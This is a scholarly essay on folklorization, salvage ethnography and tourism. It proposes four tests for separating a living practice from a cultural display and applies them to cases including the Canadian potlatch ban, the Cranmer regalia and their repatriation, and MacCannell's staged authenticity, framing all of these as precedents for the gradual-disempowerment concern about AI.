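# Cultures Kept as Display: Folklorization, Museums and Tourism as Precedents for AI

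## What does it mean to keep a culture's forms without its living practice?

Folklorization is the reworking of local traditions for outside audiences, such as when a village wedding becomes a weekend attraction or a healing dance moves to a festival stage. Anthropologists and folklorists have studied it in museums, tourism, heritage programmes and state policy towards minorities, and they disagree about how much people lose by it. Their disagreement rests on the observation that an outsider can see and record a good deal of a culture and still not know what its members are doing.

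The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described two boys who rapidly contract their right eyelids, one because of a twitch and the other to signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the example in *The Interpretation of Cultures* (1973) because a camera would record the same thing in both cases. Ryle adds a third boy, who mocks the wink as clumsy to amuse his friends and may first rehearse at home in front of a mirror. The original wink might even have been a fake, meant to make onlookers suspect a conspiracy that did not exist. These are all different acts, though the eyelid moves the same way each time. Ryle called a report of the movement alone "thin description". A "thick description" also covers what the boy is trying to do, and Geertz thought that this was the anthropologist's real job.

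Geertz treats culture as public, so he rejects the idea that the true wink is something private in the boy's head. Winking is a single act, rather than a movement plus a separate act of meaning something by it. The boy moves his eyelid among people who share a code under which that movement counts as a signal. A patient observer can therefore find out what the camera misses by learning the code and asking whom the wink was for.

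Geertz adds a harsher case that he heard about in 1968 and recorded in his field notes. In the Moroccan highlands in 1912, robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. The local trade pacts entitled Cohen to four or five times the value of the stolen goods. He went out with the sheikh who backed his pact and a party of armed men, seized the flock of the robbers' tribe and, after long negotiations, settled for five hundred sheep. The French, who had formally abolished the pacts, correctly saw a man bringing a flock home from rebel country, but they mistook him for a spy, jailed him and kept the sheep.

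### Cultural form, living practice and four tests

A *cultural form* is the part of a culture that an outsider can see or record, such as a dance, a costume, a song or a building. A *living practice*, as used here, is something people do for their own purposes, learn from one another, can change or drop, and have a stake in. This is a working definition for comparing cases, not an established one in anthropology. It gives four tests: purpose, transmission, control over change, and stakes.

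In an invented example, the reapers of a village sing as they cut wheat in a line with scythes. Later a combine harvester replaces them, and a regional dance troupe performs the song at a summer festival, in the right costumes and with real scythes.

| Test | Question | The song in the field | The song on the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why do people do it, and whose reasons are those? | To keep the scythes in time and make the hours bearable | To fill a slot in the festival office's programme |
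| Transmission | From whom do newcomers learn it, and how? | Children pick it up while they bind sheaves behind the reapers | Dancers learn it from an old recording and a choreographer |
| Control over change | Who can alter it or stop it? | The reapers, who add verses about one another and drop stale ones | The director, who has cut it to three verses |
| Stakes | What happens to the people doing it if it goes badly? | The line falls out of step, and somebody may get hurt | Thin applause, perhaps no invitation next year |

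The tune and the words can be identical in both settings, so a sound recording would not settle which one it came from.

A practice can be living even when it is performed for an audience. Many professional musicians play for strangers, for money, and still have their own reasons for playing, pupils, a say over the repertoire and a reputation to lose. Suppose the troupe's singers begin to meet on Thursdays with no festival to prepare for, teach the song to their own children, and win an argument with the director over a fourth verse. They would then have a living practice, though it would be choir singing and no longer reaping. The tests therefore apply to what particular people are doing at a particular time, not to the song itself, and most of the answers will be a matter of degree.

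The tests also don't measure whether a practice is good. Uhlig and Schneider (2024), in *Custom and Ritual in Cultural Anthropological Scholarship*, point out that communities have used customs of public rebuke to punish misconduct, and that customs can exclude and discriminate. A custom of that kind might easily pass all four tests, even though its victims would not miss it.

In *Final Reflections*, the folklorist Regina Bendix (2005) lists the usual ways a form is separated from its practice, including collecting, exhibiting, staging, recording and selling, and observes that under such treatment "dance turns into a performance of dance". She says political movements and businesses have always picked the aesthetically elaborate practices, because audiences more readily let a part stand for the whole when it pleases their senses. This would explain why dance and song are displayed far more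 often than, for example, the way a village settles its debts. If she is right, the forms that survive as display are a skewed sample of the culture.

### From folklorism to folklorization

Since the 1960s, German-speaking folklorists have used the word *Folklorismus*, or folklorism, for cases like the harvest song on the stage. In a 1962 article, Hans Moser defined it as the second-hand transmission and presentation of culture, and admitted that a more precise definition still escaped him (Poljak Istenič 2011, *Texts and Contexts of Folklorism*). Versions of the word go back to the 1930s, when Russian scholars used it for novelists' borrowings from oral literature, although Moser is often credited with coining it. His colleague Hermann Bausinger (1966), in *Zur Kritik der Folklorismuskritik*, wrote that Moser had taken it from the sociology of culture. Moser's own contribution was to observe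 that interest in folk culture was growing, especially where the culture was disappearing, but that hardly anyone wanted the old forms back as they had been, and people took only what suited their present interests.

Moser's other term, *Rücklauf* (translated as "feedback" or "backflow"), refers to the return of scholars' interpretations into the custom itself. The folklorist Valdimar Hafstein (2018) describes the process in *Intangible Heritage as a Festival; or, Folklorization Revisited*. A scholar studies a festival and publishes a theory of its origin or symbolism. Local people learn of the theory, begin to explain the festival that way, and perhaps adjust the costumes to match. A generation later, another fieldworker interviews them and records the earlier scholar's theory as though it were tradition. Carter (2016) applies the concept to present-day Krampus and Perchten parades, processions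 of masked figures in which academic and popular accounts of the tradition keep mixing.

Members of carnival societies in south-west Germany came to believe in a past that was borrowed or invented. Uhlig and Schneider, drawing on the work of Werner Mezger, describe societies, many of them founded in the 1970s, that called themselves "historic" on the basis of a new mask modelled on a figure from local legend. At its ten- or eleven-year anniversary, a society might promote itself to "old-historic". Representatives of the carnival took deep offence when anyone doubted its pre-Christian origins.

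This complicates the test of purpose, because performers may sincerely explain what they do with reasons that come from a book or a brochure. Stated reasons are therefore weaker evidence than what people do: who turns up when there are no visitors, who teaches the young, and who gets their way when someone wants a change. Moser wanted folklorists to separate real folk culture from the second-hand layer, but Bausinger thought this was hopeless because the two are intertwined.

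The related English word, folklorization, has a more confused history. In 1973 Américo Paredes used it for the way a folk tradition absorbs foreign material and adapts it to its own patterns, as when the story of a train robbery became a ballad about ethnic conflict. The present, nearly opposite meaning took hold after 1991, when the ethnomusicologist Thomas Turino applied the word to the Peruvian state's contests, stage shows and folklore schools for Andean music. *Rethinking Folklorization in Ecuador* (McDowell 2010) traces this history and gives the definition that later writers quote. To folklorize is to "remove traditional expressive culture from an original point of production" and relocate it to a distant setting where others consume it. The word "remove" fits a carved mask better than a song, because a troupe can take a song to the capital without taking it away from the village.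 Whether the village keeps singing it is a separate question.

McDowell gives the definition in order to challenge the pessimism that usually surrounds it. His evidence comes from the Runa, Quichua-speaking people around the Ecuadorian market town of Otavalo. One afternoon his host, Luis Alberto, explained local beliefs to him by reading them aloud from a locally published book, item by item, like a radio announcer. When he came to the belief that dogs howl at night because they see souls, his wife, Maruja, reminded him of the time he was walking home drunk at one in the morning and met a faceless figure in a black cape. It kept dragging him back down into a creek bed until he remembered that one must hit an evil spirit with the left hand. Luis Alberto stopped relying on the book, got to his feet and acted out the struggle.

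McDowell found something similar on the compact discs that Runa bands sell to tourists. He collected more than thirty discs and looked at about 129 songs. Well over half were wholly or partly in Quichua, which few tourists can follow. In about a tenth, the singers urged listeners to live properly, echoing a kind of speech that the Runa keep for ceremonies and moral counsel. These messages also reach the Runa themselves, because the discs circulate in their communities, often as pirated copies, and a local radio station plays the music.

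The discs are the stronger evidence about purpose and control, because they show Runa musicians choosing the words and Runa listeners seeking them out. The ghost story had an audience of foreign guests, as McDowell concedes, though he had seen Runa tell stories to one another in much the same way. It shows that one man still took the belief seriously, but not whether his neighbours' children will learn about the left hand.

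By the time McDowell wrote, folklorization had also become the name of an official threat. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organization, uses it when outside interest in a tradition grows so strong that it endangers the tradition. In 2003 it honoured three hugely popular festivals and worried about all of them on this ground. It said that Mexico's Day of the Dead faced no major threat but could easily lose its significance for those who keep it. At Binche in Belgium, it held, media and commercial interests had distorted the image of the Gille, the carnival's emblematic figure. And it named commercialization as a possible danger to the carnival of Barranquilla in Colombia, a festival that by UNESCO's own account grew out of the openness of a trading city. Hafstein sets out the reasoning behind such warnings: people start to treat the practice as an object, objects can be sold, and what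 sells to strangers drifts away from the community or at least alters the community's relation to it. (He himself prefers a wider sense of the word, in which folklorization is the spread of folklorists' ways of seeing into everyday life.)

### Ending, change and replacement

The practice of a threatened tradition can end, change, or be replaced by a display. These outcomes call for different responses, but people tend to conflate them when they talk about threatened traditions.

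The end of a cultural practice is at least easy to recognize. When a combine harvester replaces reapers who sang as they worked, the singing stops, and within fifty years nobody knows the tune. That may be a real loss, or the reapers may be delighted to be rid of the scythes and everything that went with them, but either way nobody will claim that the song is still alive.

Change is much more common, and it can look alarming from outside. The James Bond film *Spectre* (2015) opens with a Day of the Dead parade through Mexico City that the film-makers invented. The next year the city held one, on the initiative of the tourism minister, who expected visitors to come looking for it. Uhlig and Schneider tell this story without dismay because they think customs always serve current needs, and commercial needs are as much a part of social life as any other. The parade does not seem to have taken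 anything away, since the older festival centres on remembering dead relatives, which can continue alongside a procession for tourists.

A display alone, then, is weak evidence about the practice behind it. In 1999 performers from Jemaa el-Fna, the market square of Marrakech, recreated the square in the Tuileries Gardens in Paris. Tax rules prevented the herbalists from selling their herbs, so they acted out selling them to people who, as Hafstein remarks, had not come to buy. The recreation did not function as a market, but the real square was still there in Marrakech.

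Replacement occurs when the practice has stopped, or nearly stopped, but the display continues. Hafstein mentions Galičnik in Macedonia, where a village wedding used to take up to eight days. Visitors now see a staged re-creation that fits into a weekend, draws thousands and has the tourism ministry's backing. This kind of outcome is the most likely to go unnoticed, because the signs people normally look for suggest that the practice is thriving. Attendance is up, the costumes are in better repair than ever, and the event is extensively filmed.

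Some cases are hard to classify as either change or replacement. In Heidelberg, people marked the Summer Day by going door to door in early spring and asking for gifts. Respectable citizens had come to see this as begging. In 1893 an association of merchants and businessmen, with help from professors and students, turned the custom into an organized children's parade, which drew crowds from the surrounding area and brought in a good deal of money. Other towns copied it. Uhlig and Schneider present this as a reform that suited middle-class taste, and for the city as a whole "change" seems the right word. But the people who used to knock on doors had lost the gifts, and other people now decided what the day should be. For them it was closer to a replacement. The tests therefore have to be applied separately to each group with a part in the custom, and the results may differ.

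These cases are relevant to gradual disempowerment, a hypothesis some writers on AI risk take seriously, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them. The recognizable forms of human life could continue, perhaps maintained by an AI, while people lost their own reasons for keeping them and the power to change them. Museums, tourist boards and heritage officials have already tried to preserve the forms of other people's lives, and scholars have studied some of the results for decades.

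## How did museums come to display ways of life that were being suppressed?

Many European and American scholars of the nineteenth century expected the Indigenous peoples of North America to die out or be absorbed into settler society. The expectation had some basis, since epidemics and the loss of land had already killed a large part of some populations. It prompted salvage ethnography, the effort to collect a people's masks, tools, vocabularies and myths while there were still old people who could explain them. In 1970 the anthropologist Jacob Gruber described how deeply this sense of urgency had shaped his discipline.

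Collectors who reason this way take the disappearance as given, and this affects what they collect. A collector with one season and a small budget buys whatever looks oldest, asks the elderly about their youth and ignores newer possessions such as a sewing machine. The museum then receives little evidence of how people are managing in the present, which makes it look as though they are not managing. The collector also has little reason to ask who or what is making the people disappear, or whether anyone could stop it.

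In British Columbia, the law was part of the reason museums came to display suppressed ways of life. Paterson, in *'Return to Sender'*, writes that private collectors and then museums bought ceremonial art there on the premise of "saving" it from a dying race. In Paterson's account, far more of this art reached collections when the Canadian government outlawed the potlatch, the ceremony at which people used much of it. The ban gave families who could be jailed for using a mask a new reason to sell it, so even collectors who opposed the ban could benefit from it.

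### Boas and Mason

Franz Boas, a young German scholar later called the father of American anthropology, spent the autumn and winter of 1886 collecting masks and other ceremonial objects on the British Columbia coast, less than two years after the potlatch ban took effect. He also became an outspoken opponent of the ban, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Potlatch Ban*.

On the way there he had visited the United States National Museum in Washington. Its curator of ethnology, Otis Mason, sorted objects by family, genus and species, as a biologist sorts specimens. A cabinet might hold only musical instruments from around the world, arranged from the simplest to the most advanced. Mason assumed that like causes produce like effects, so two distant peoples who made similar tools had probably reached a similar stage on a single path of progress that all humanity followed. The best-known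 champion of this "typological" system was the English collector Augustus Pitt Rivers. Chapman's *Typological Displays in Context* contrasts it with the "geographical" system, which keeps objects from the same place together.

Boas attacked Mason's arrangement in the journal *Science* in May 1887. He argued that like effects come from unlike causes far more often than from like ones. *Franz Boas og det moderne etnografiske museums (u)mulighed* (Kjærgaard, 2013) recounts one of his examples, the rattle. People all over the world make rattles, but some give them to children, others make music with them, and others use them to summon spirits. On a shelf, the rattles look like a single invention, and nobody could tell their uses apart by looking.

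Boas therefore thought a museum should put the rattle next to other things from the same people and employ fieldworkers to find out what those people did with it. His larger aim was to convince visitors that civilization is relative and that their concepts hold true only within their own civilization.

Mason replied that ethnology would be sound only when it used the methods of the biologist. He was partly right. Visitors can learn about fire drills by comparing a row of them, and Boas himself wanted many near-identical pieces from neighbouring peoples, because only then could he tell what was characteristic of a tribe from what was incidental. But the row is not evidence of what the makers believed or how far they had "advanced".

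Boas and Mason got on better than their printed exchange suggests. *An Emissary from Berlin* (Penaloza Patzak, 2018) follows the letters they wrote in the same weeks. Boas had told his former chief in Berlin that, on principle, he would not give the Washington museum anything. But when Berlin proposed a swap between the two museums, Boas promptly offered Washington part of his collection, and in a letter about the deal Mason thanked him for his candour in *Science*. In October 1887 Mason entered nine pieces in his ledger. Four of them, a painted mask and three rings of red cedar bark, came from the Kwakwaka'wakw, the Kwak'wala-speaking peoples of northern Vancouver Island and the nearby coast, whom older books call the Kwakiutl. Boas had promised notes on the tradition behind each object. The objects lasted, but all that survives of the notes is some jottings in the margins of the ledger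 and some pencilled German on the remains of a few tags.

Twenty years later Boas had doubts about his own remedy of arranging objects by people. By 1907 he had left museum work for a university, and he told a critic of his former museum that objects show only a small part of cultural life. If one tribe worships with many objects and another with almost none, the second will seem in a museum to have hardly any religion, though its religion may be just as alive. Arranging objects by people therefore corrects Mason's mistake about rattles but still leaves out practices that left no objects behind.

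### Living people in another time

Boas also overlooked some of the Native life of his own time. *Outlawed Social Life*, an essay published by the art exhibition documenta 14, describes him passing over the Native people he met in west-coast cities, especially those in European dress, and travelling further up Vancouver Island in an unsuccessful search for "absolute difference".

The anthropologist Johannes Fabian argued in *Time and the Other* (1983) that ethnographers routinely write about living people as if they belonged to the past, and that this contradicts their own fieldwork. In the field they have to share time with people as they ask questions, wait, misunderstand and get corrected. When they write, they call the same people "primitive", "tribal" or "traditional", words that assign them to a stage the writer's own society has supposedly passed. Fabian called this the denial of coevalness,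 meaning the refusal to treat living people as one's contemporaries. He also objected to the "ethnographic present", the habit of writing "the Kwakiutl hold feasts" with no date attached. Such a sentence never goes out of date, so if the Kwakwaka'wakw of a later year do something else, a reader will conclude that they have strayed from their culture.

Mason's cabinets presented geographically distant peoples as if they belonged to an earlier time. Cases that grouped objects by people, as Boas preferred, can also make a people seem unchanged since the objects were bought. The choice of building added to the impression that these peoples belonged to the past. Jacknis (2006) notes in *A New Thing?* that natural history museums treated Native peoples together with the nature of the contested lands they lived in, while nineteenth-century art museums generally kept to Western culture and its direct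 ancestors. A visitor could see a Kwakwaka'wakw mask in the same building as the fossils.

A defender of the ethnographic present might argue that the tense is only a convention and that a dated label would fix the problem, which is probably true for a careful reader. The convention does more damage when the reader has power over the people described, because an official who has learned that their ceremonies belong to the past will see a present-day ceremony as an obstacle.

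In her essay *Objects of Ethnography* (1991), the performance and folklore scholar Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett argued that ethnographic objects are "made, not found". A mask worn in a dance becomes ethnographic only when an ethnographer decides that it is a specimen, decides where it begins and ends, detaches it and carries it off. Deciding where an object begins and ends is hard, because a museum that exhibits a teacup might also need the saucer, the spoon, the tea, the table and the conversation. Whatever the curator chooses to include, the exhibit will leave out something that mattered to the people who used the object.

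The museum then has to substitute something for what it cut away. In her terms, it can work "in situ", by rebuilding the surroundings with a diorama, mannequins or live performers, or "in context", with labels, charts and neighbouring objects. Either way, the curator chooses how much to rebuild and whose explanation to print. Kjærgaard mentions that Boas arranged live performances by Kwakwaka'wakw groups at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. At the time, under Canadian law, the same people could be jailed for dancing at their own ceremonies.

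### The ban and the Cranmer potlatch

*The History of the Potlatch Collection*, by the U'mista Cultural Centre, the Kwakwaka'wakw institution that now holds many of the masks, explains that potlatch hosts marked births, marriages, deaths, new names and new chiefs by performing the stories of their ancestors. The hosts gave guests presents for witnessing these performances. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *'Mimkwamlis Potlatch (Memkumlis Raid)* adds that potlatches established claims to names, powers and rights over hunting and fishing territories. In a society without writing, dancing a mask in front of several hundred people helped to record such claims, much as a land registry does.

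Canada banned the potlatch from 1885 to 1951. Under the first version of the law, anyone who took part or encouraged others to faced two to six months in jail. Officials struggled to enforce it for some time because the wording was too vague to hold up in court. Parliament then rewrote it so broadly that, according to the U'mista Cultural Centre, a guest at an Indian Christmas dinner could have gone to prison.

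William Halliday, the government's Indian agent at Alert Bay, became more interested in enforcing the potlatch ban from about 1913, when Duncan Campbell Scott became the senior official for Indian affairs in Ottawa. A further amendment in 1918, which Halliday had pressed for, made it practical for him to act (The Advocate, a British Columbia lawyers' magazine, 2021). First Nations and some settler allies had been petitioning against the law since the 1880s. Some of them argued that a potlatch was no worse than the settlers' theatres, banks and saloons. In one case before 1921, the Crown dropped its charges after 79 men signed a promise not to potlatch for as long as the law remained unchanged.

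Scott complained in December 1921 that dances on the reserves were increasing and tended to "disorganize the efforts which the Department is putting forth" to make Indians self-supporting. Bill Cranmer, a hereditary chief of the 'Namgis, one of the Kwakwaka'wakw nations, told APTN News that the real purpose was to "destroy the structure of the society of our people" (*As Christmas approaches, ‘Na̱mǥis chief recalls mass arrests*). Both statements can be true, because the potlatch organized property and rank, and the department wanted to organize them differently.

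That same month Bill's father, Dan Cranmer, held what several accounts call the largest potlatch ever recorded on the coast. He held it at 'Mimkwamlis, on Village Island, the home of his wife Emma's family and out of sight of the police at Alert Bay. His people shipped the goods there at night. The Advocate reports that it lasted five days and ended on Christmas Day, while The Canadian Encyclopedia reports that it began that day. About 300 to 400 people were invited. Emma's family returned the property Dan had given them at the marriage, and he gave this and much else to the guests, including canoes, pool tables, sewing machines, gramophones, violins and cash.

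A salvage collector would have left the pool tables behind, though they are good evidence of a living practice because they show hosts adopting new goods for their own purposes. Boas had made the general point in 1896, in *Boas on the Limitations of the Comparative Method*, that peoples easily absorb some foreign elements and reject others.

The 1921 gathering passes all four tests. The participants met to settle a marriage account and have their standing witnessed. Younger people learned the histories by watching others perform them. The stakes included rank, rights and a large amount of property, as well as the risk of jail. Control over change needs more care, since the U'mista Cultural Centre says its people put their stories into songs and dances "so they will not change". A practice can be living without changing much if its own members keep it fixed, as the Kwakwaka'wakw did with their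 stories while letting the gifts vary.

### What happened to the regalia

The police made no arrests on the island, although people often speak of a raid. They collected evidence for several weeks, partly from informants who had written down names, and prosecutors laid charges on 1 February 1922. The charges included making speeches, dancing, and carrying or receiving gifts.

Accounts of the outcome differ. The usual figure is 45 people charged, of whom 22 received suspended sentences, 20 went to prison and three awaited an appeal. U'mista Cultural Centre's *The Start of the Potlatch Ban* gives 22 imprisoned. Halliday's own tally from April 1922, reproduced in The Advocate, lists 58 charges, which led to nine dismissals, 23 suspended sentences, 22 two-month terms and four six-month terms. Early release was arranged for three of those four. One person can face several charges, which may partly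 explain his higher figure.

Halliday and his fellow magistrate had offered suspended sentences to first offenders who signed a promise to give up the potlatch and surrendered their ceremonial property. Each community decided separately whether to accept, and the court sentenced people according to their tribe. The 'Namgis accepted, but others refused, and some of their members went to Oakalla, a prison near Vancouver. One man held a "grease potlatch" to cleanse himself after he came home from the prison.

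At Cape Mudge, where the community also gave in, a teenager watched a scow take away the masks, headdresses and coppers, which were shield-shaped copper plates of great value at a potlatch. The old people on the shore said, "There is nothing left now. We might as well go home," and the witness explained that by going home they meant dying.

Nobody knows exactly how much they handed over. Halliday measured at least 300 cubic feet. Counts of the pieces range from more than 300 in *A century ago a secret potlatch continued an Indigenous tradition* (Knox, 2021) to about 600 in The Canadian Encyclopedia and 750 in *Bringing the potlatch home*, from the Canadian Museum for Human Rights.

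Halliday first piled the masks and other pieces in his woodshed. He then borrowed the Anglican parish hall to unpack and list them, and agreed to exhibit them for a couple of days to pay for the hall. Visitors paid admission and photographed the masks. He sold 33 pieces to George Heye, a New York collector, for which Ottawa reprimanded him. Most of the rest went to the Victoria Memorial Museum in Ottawa and the Royal Ontario Museum in Toronto. Scott and Donald Angerman, the police sergeant who had made the arrests, each picked out some pieces for themselves. In October 1922 Scott reminded the museum in Ottawa that "these curios" still belonged to his department.

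The display of the same masks in the parish hall fails every test. Halliday, an official who wanted to end the ceremony, showed them to cover the rent of the room, and would have been short if the show had failed. Visitors learned about the masks from him, and the department decided where each one went.

But the masks were only part of the potlatch, so losing them did not necessarily end it. Halliday reported to Ottawa that the potlatch "has been killed". Officials seem to have mistaken the objects for the practice, as a visitor to Mason's cabinets might. Some 'Namgis may have stopped for a time. Elsewhere, hosts carried gifts from house to house so that there was no gathering to raid. A guide at the cultural centre told the NZ Herald that others held potlatches in bad weather, when the agents could not reach the islands. These people continued for the same purposes as before, with more at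 stake. Transmission suffered most, because a gift delivered at the door came with no crowd of witnesses and no dance for a child to watch. For about three decades, some Kwakwaka'wakw continued the potlatch without much of its form, while museums held the masks.

Parliament dropped the potlatch ban from the Indian Act in 1951. Two years later, the carver and chief Mungo Martin hosted the first public potlatch since the ban ended, in a house he had built beside the provincial museum in Victoria.

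Kwakwaka'wakw families began asking for their regalia back in the 1950s and 1960s, and in 1974 they formed the U'mista Cultural Society to negotiate. The national museums agreed on condition that the pieces go into new museums built for them. U'mista Cultural Centre's *The Meaning of U'mista* reports that two such museums opened, at Cape Mudge in July 1979 and at Alert Bay in November 1980, and that each family decided which would hold its regalia. The Royal Ontario Museum returned its share in 1988. Heye's pieces had passed to the Smithsonian's National Museum of the American Indian, which returned material in 1993 and 2002, according to The Advocate (Knox dates the first return to 1994). One transformation mask reached the British Museum by way of a small museum in Kent and is now in Alert Bay on long-term loan. Bill Cranmer believes a handful of pieces are still in other museums or private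 hands.

*U'mista* was the word for the return of people whom raiders had taken captive. Here it refers to objects, which went to another museum on terms set by the institutions that had held them, so the third stage gives a mixed result. Purpose and control over change have largely returned to the Kwakwaka'wakw, who choose what to show and what to say about it. James Clifford, a historian of anthropology who wrote about the Alert Bay centre in 1991, found the masks displayed without glass, in roughly the order in which they would appear at a potlatch. There is some evidence of transmission too. *Potlatch 67–67 artists creating new forms of expression*, in Vancouver Island Free Daily, reports that the artist Connie Watts, who has Kwakwaka'wakw ancestry, learned family history while touring the centre, and that her large sculpture at Vancouver airport is connected to a former potlatch mask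 at the centre. The stakes depend on whether people hold potlatches, which is not up to a museum. Bill Cranmer, at least, has hosted one in Alert Bay.

### Did the museums save anything?

Museums have long defended such collections by arguing that if nobody had collected in the 1880s, there would be nothing left to return. Wood and cedar bark rot quickly on a wet coast, fires destroy houses, and heirs sell things.

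This argument is strong for peoples whose carvers had stopped work. It is weaker where carvers were still working, because they could replace a rotten mask with little loss to the practice. It also depends on what threatened the object. In December 1921, the only threat to the Cranmer regalia was the government, not neglect. The museums received the regalia from the department that had forced its owners to choose between giving up their masks and going to jail.

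Once Halliday had the pile in his woodshed, though, a public museum was a better place for a mask than a private house. Museums kept catalogues, which helped the families trace what they had lost, while U'mista is still looking for an unknown number of other objects. But this defence has two weaknesses. U'mista says the federal government had to admit that it had not looked after the pieces properly. And any need for safekeeping that the ban had created ended when the ban did in 1951, yet the first pieces went home 28 years later and the Toronto pieces 37 years later.

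Recording songs did less harm than removing objects. In 1938 Boas made numerous recordings of Dan Cranmer, who had carried on potlatching in secret. Cranmer still had his songs afterwards, so his family lost nothing. Such recordings can matter a great deal to people who later want to revive a practice, but the potlatch continued in those years because people broke the law, not because it was recorded.

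### Consent before display

The strongest current rule is the US Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act. Since 1990 it has required federal agencies, and museums that receive federal money, to return human remains and certain cultural items to lineal descendants, tribes and Native Hawaiian organizations. Under revised regulations that took effect on 12 January 2024, museums must also obtain free, prior and informed consent before they exhibit these remains and items, give anyone access to them or allow research on them. The cultural items covered are funerary objects, sacred objects and objects that belong to a group as a whole, so an ordinary basket may fall outside the rule.

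Museums reacted within weeks. The Field Museum in Chicago covered several display cases, and the American Museum of Natural History in New York closed its Eastern Woodlands and Great Plains halls. Undark's *Why There's No Hall of European Peoples* describes how the New York museum had already begun to revise its displays. In 2018 the museum added labels to the glass of a 1939 diorama of Lenape delegates meeting the Dutch leader Peter Stuyvesant, pointing out what the scene got wrong. In 2022 it reopened its Northwest Coast Hall, which Boas had first arranged, with more than a thousand old and new pieces that it had chosen with Indigenous communities. Older halls upstairs still showed the earlier approach. Museums have until January 2029 to consult the tribes and update their inventories of remains and funerary objects, so in 2026 much of this work is unfinished.

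Under the four tests, the consent rule gives a community part of the control over change by letting it stop a display. The rule does not return the object to anyone. It also would not have helped the Cranmers, because the act gives no standing to Canadian First Nations and exempts the Smithsonian, where Heye's purchases ended up.

For many communities, access matters as much as consent. In *National Indigenous History Month* (2023), from the Museum of Anthropology in Vancouver, the Nuxalk speaker Snxakila (Clyde Tallio) says that he and others have found well over a thousand Nuxalk pieces in museums, but that most Nuxalk artists cannot travel to see or hold them. He has mixed feelings about this, and wants visitors at least to understand that the pieces are "not just art". A Haisla contributor hopes that a successor will use one piece in a new dance.

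Museums in Canada still return objects largely through negotiation. On 21 June 2025 the Tla'amin Nation, north of Vancouver, celebrated the return of two mortuary poles, along with masks, paddles and baskets, from the Museum of Anthropology and the Museum of Vancouver. The Tyee's *Historic Mortuary Poles Return Tlaamin Nation* (2025) reports that more than 400 people came, many in regalia. The ceremony was part of the opening of a cultural centre that is also the first big house in Tla'amin territory since fire destroyed the last one in 1918.

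## Does performing for tourists empty a ritual of meaning?

Museums usually took objects away from the people who used them, while tourism brings strangers to see the objects where they are. The dancers keep their masks and may earn some money, but they can end up dancing when and how the visitors like. In 1977 the anthropologist Davydd Greenwood used a parade in a small Basque town to argue that this can destroy a ritual for the people who perform it. Wilson, in a chapter on the anthropology of tourism, calls Greenwood's paper one of the most powerful and most often quoted indictments of tourism in the literature. Yet the parade continues, and the townspeople have been fighting over it for thirty years.

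### Front regions, back regions and the spaces between

The sociologist Erving Goffman observed that most establishments have a front region, where staff meet customers or hosts meet guests, and a back region, where staff prepare and relax. In a restaurant, these are the dining room and the kitchen. Performers move between the two, the audience sees only the front, and outsiders see neither. Keeping the audience out of the back region matters because it hides anything that would make the performance less convincing, such as a cook picking a chop up off the floor.

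*Staged Authenticity* (MacCannell, 1973) applies this distinction to tourism. MacCannell observed that people in modern societies connect truth with intimacy. Belonging to a group partly means having access to its back regions, so a visitor who wants to know how people really live tries to get behind the front. Sometimes this happens by luck. A cloth merchant in the Damascus bazaar invited one woman to see his silk factory, then threw open a door behind the counter to show a dark little room where two men in their underwear sat on the floor, passing a shuttle back and forth across a hand loom. The merchant said that a bolt of silk took a year to weave, and closed the door.

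When many visitors want this sort of experience, someone will start supplying it. Hosts can open a back region as it is, tidy it first, or build an imitation. MacCannell arranged the possibilities in six stages, from front to back.

| Stage | What the visitor enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary front region | A reception office |
| 2 | A front region with decorations that recall a back region | A seafood restaurant with a fishing net on the wall |
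| 3 | A front region made to look entirely like a back region | A simulated moon walk for television viewers |
| 4 | A back region that is open to outsiders | Official revelations about secret diplomatic talks |
| 5 | A back region that people have cleaned up because outsiders sometimes look in | An orchestra rehearsal with a paying audience |
| 6 | A back region in Goffman's full sense | A boiler room |

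Visitors can easily tell that the restaurant with the net isn't a fishing boat. They start to make mistakes at stage 3, because a good imitation is hard to tell from stage 4. The Marrakech herbalists who acted out sales in a Paris park were at stage 3, while their own market square, where tourists wander among people buying herbs, is probably at stage 4 or 5. MacCannell admitted that clear signs of each stage might be hard to find in practice.

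MacCannell also wrote that a false back is more insidious than a false front. His reasoning seems to be that people who face a front know there is something behind it, so they keep some doubts. A false back removes those doubts because visitors believe they have already seen behind the front. He called this a "superlie, the kind that drips with sincerity". He was partly voicing a complaint that intellectuals make about tourism, and elsewhere in the paper he is less severe.

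A staged back region may contain nothing false. In 1971 diners at a new restaurant in Copenhagen had to walk past the kitchen to reach their tables, and passers-by pressed their noses to the window to watch the four cooks. The associate manager admitted that the kitchen was "a come-hither", but the cooks were making the dinner. During the Apollo 13 emergency in 1970, tourists at the Manned Spacecraft Center stared through plate glass at reporters covering the mission and could hear the voice of Mission Control. One young man said that being there was like being part of it. The danger to the astronauts and the reporters' work were both real, but he could only watch and listen.

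Goffman's regions therefore help establish who gets to look, but not why the people on view do what they do or whether they could stop. A closed-off area may also contain nothing of interest, although MacCannell notes that people tend to suspect secrets there.

### Do tourists want the real thing?

The historian Daniel Boorstin attacked tourist attractions in *The Image* (1961), twelve years before MacCannell. He called them "pseudo-events", contrived products that people consume in places where the real thing is "as free as air". He wrote that attractions keep "the natives in quarantine" while the tourist looks at them through a picture window. Boorstin blamed the tourists, who he thought wait for interesting things to happen instead of working to meet people and find adventure, as travellers do. He described tourists as most at home in a restaurant built above a superhighway, eating off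 a paper mat that shows where the other such restaurants are.

MacCannell replied that none of the travellers' accounts he had collected supported Boorstin's claim that tourists want contrived experiences. One writer recommended the Spanish town of Frigliana for being "a living village" instead of a restoration. Another boarded a mail boat in the Bahamas because a hotel manager had said that tourists never took it. MacCannell thought that tourists, like Boorstin, want real places, and that their search for them leads them to contrived ones. The harder they try to get behind the scenes, the more likely they are to arrive somewhere designed for visitors who want to do that. He added that Boorstin's dislike of other tourists is very common among tourists.

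His evidence has an obvious bias. Much of it came from newspaper travel pages, and most of the rest from relatives, students and acquaintances. People who write about their holidays for the *New York Times* probably take more pride than most in avoiding the usual tourist spots. Yet even some of these writers didn't seem to mind a little fakery, including one who noticed well-tailored navy slacks and a baby-blue cashmere sweater under the robes of a rug seller in Tangier.

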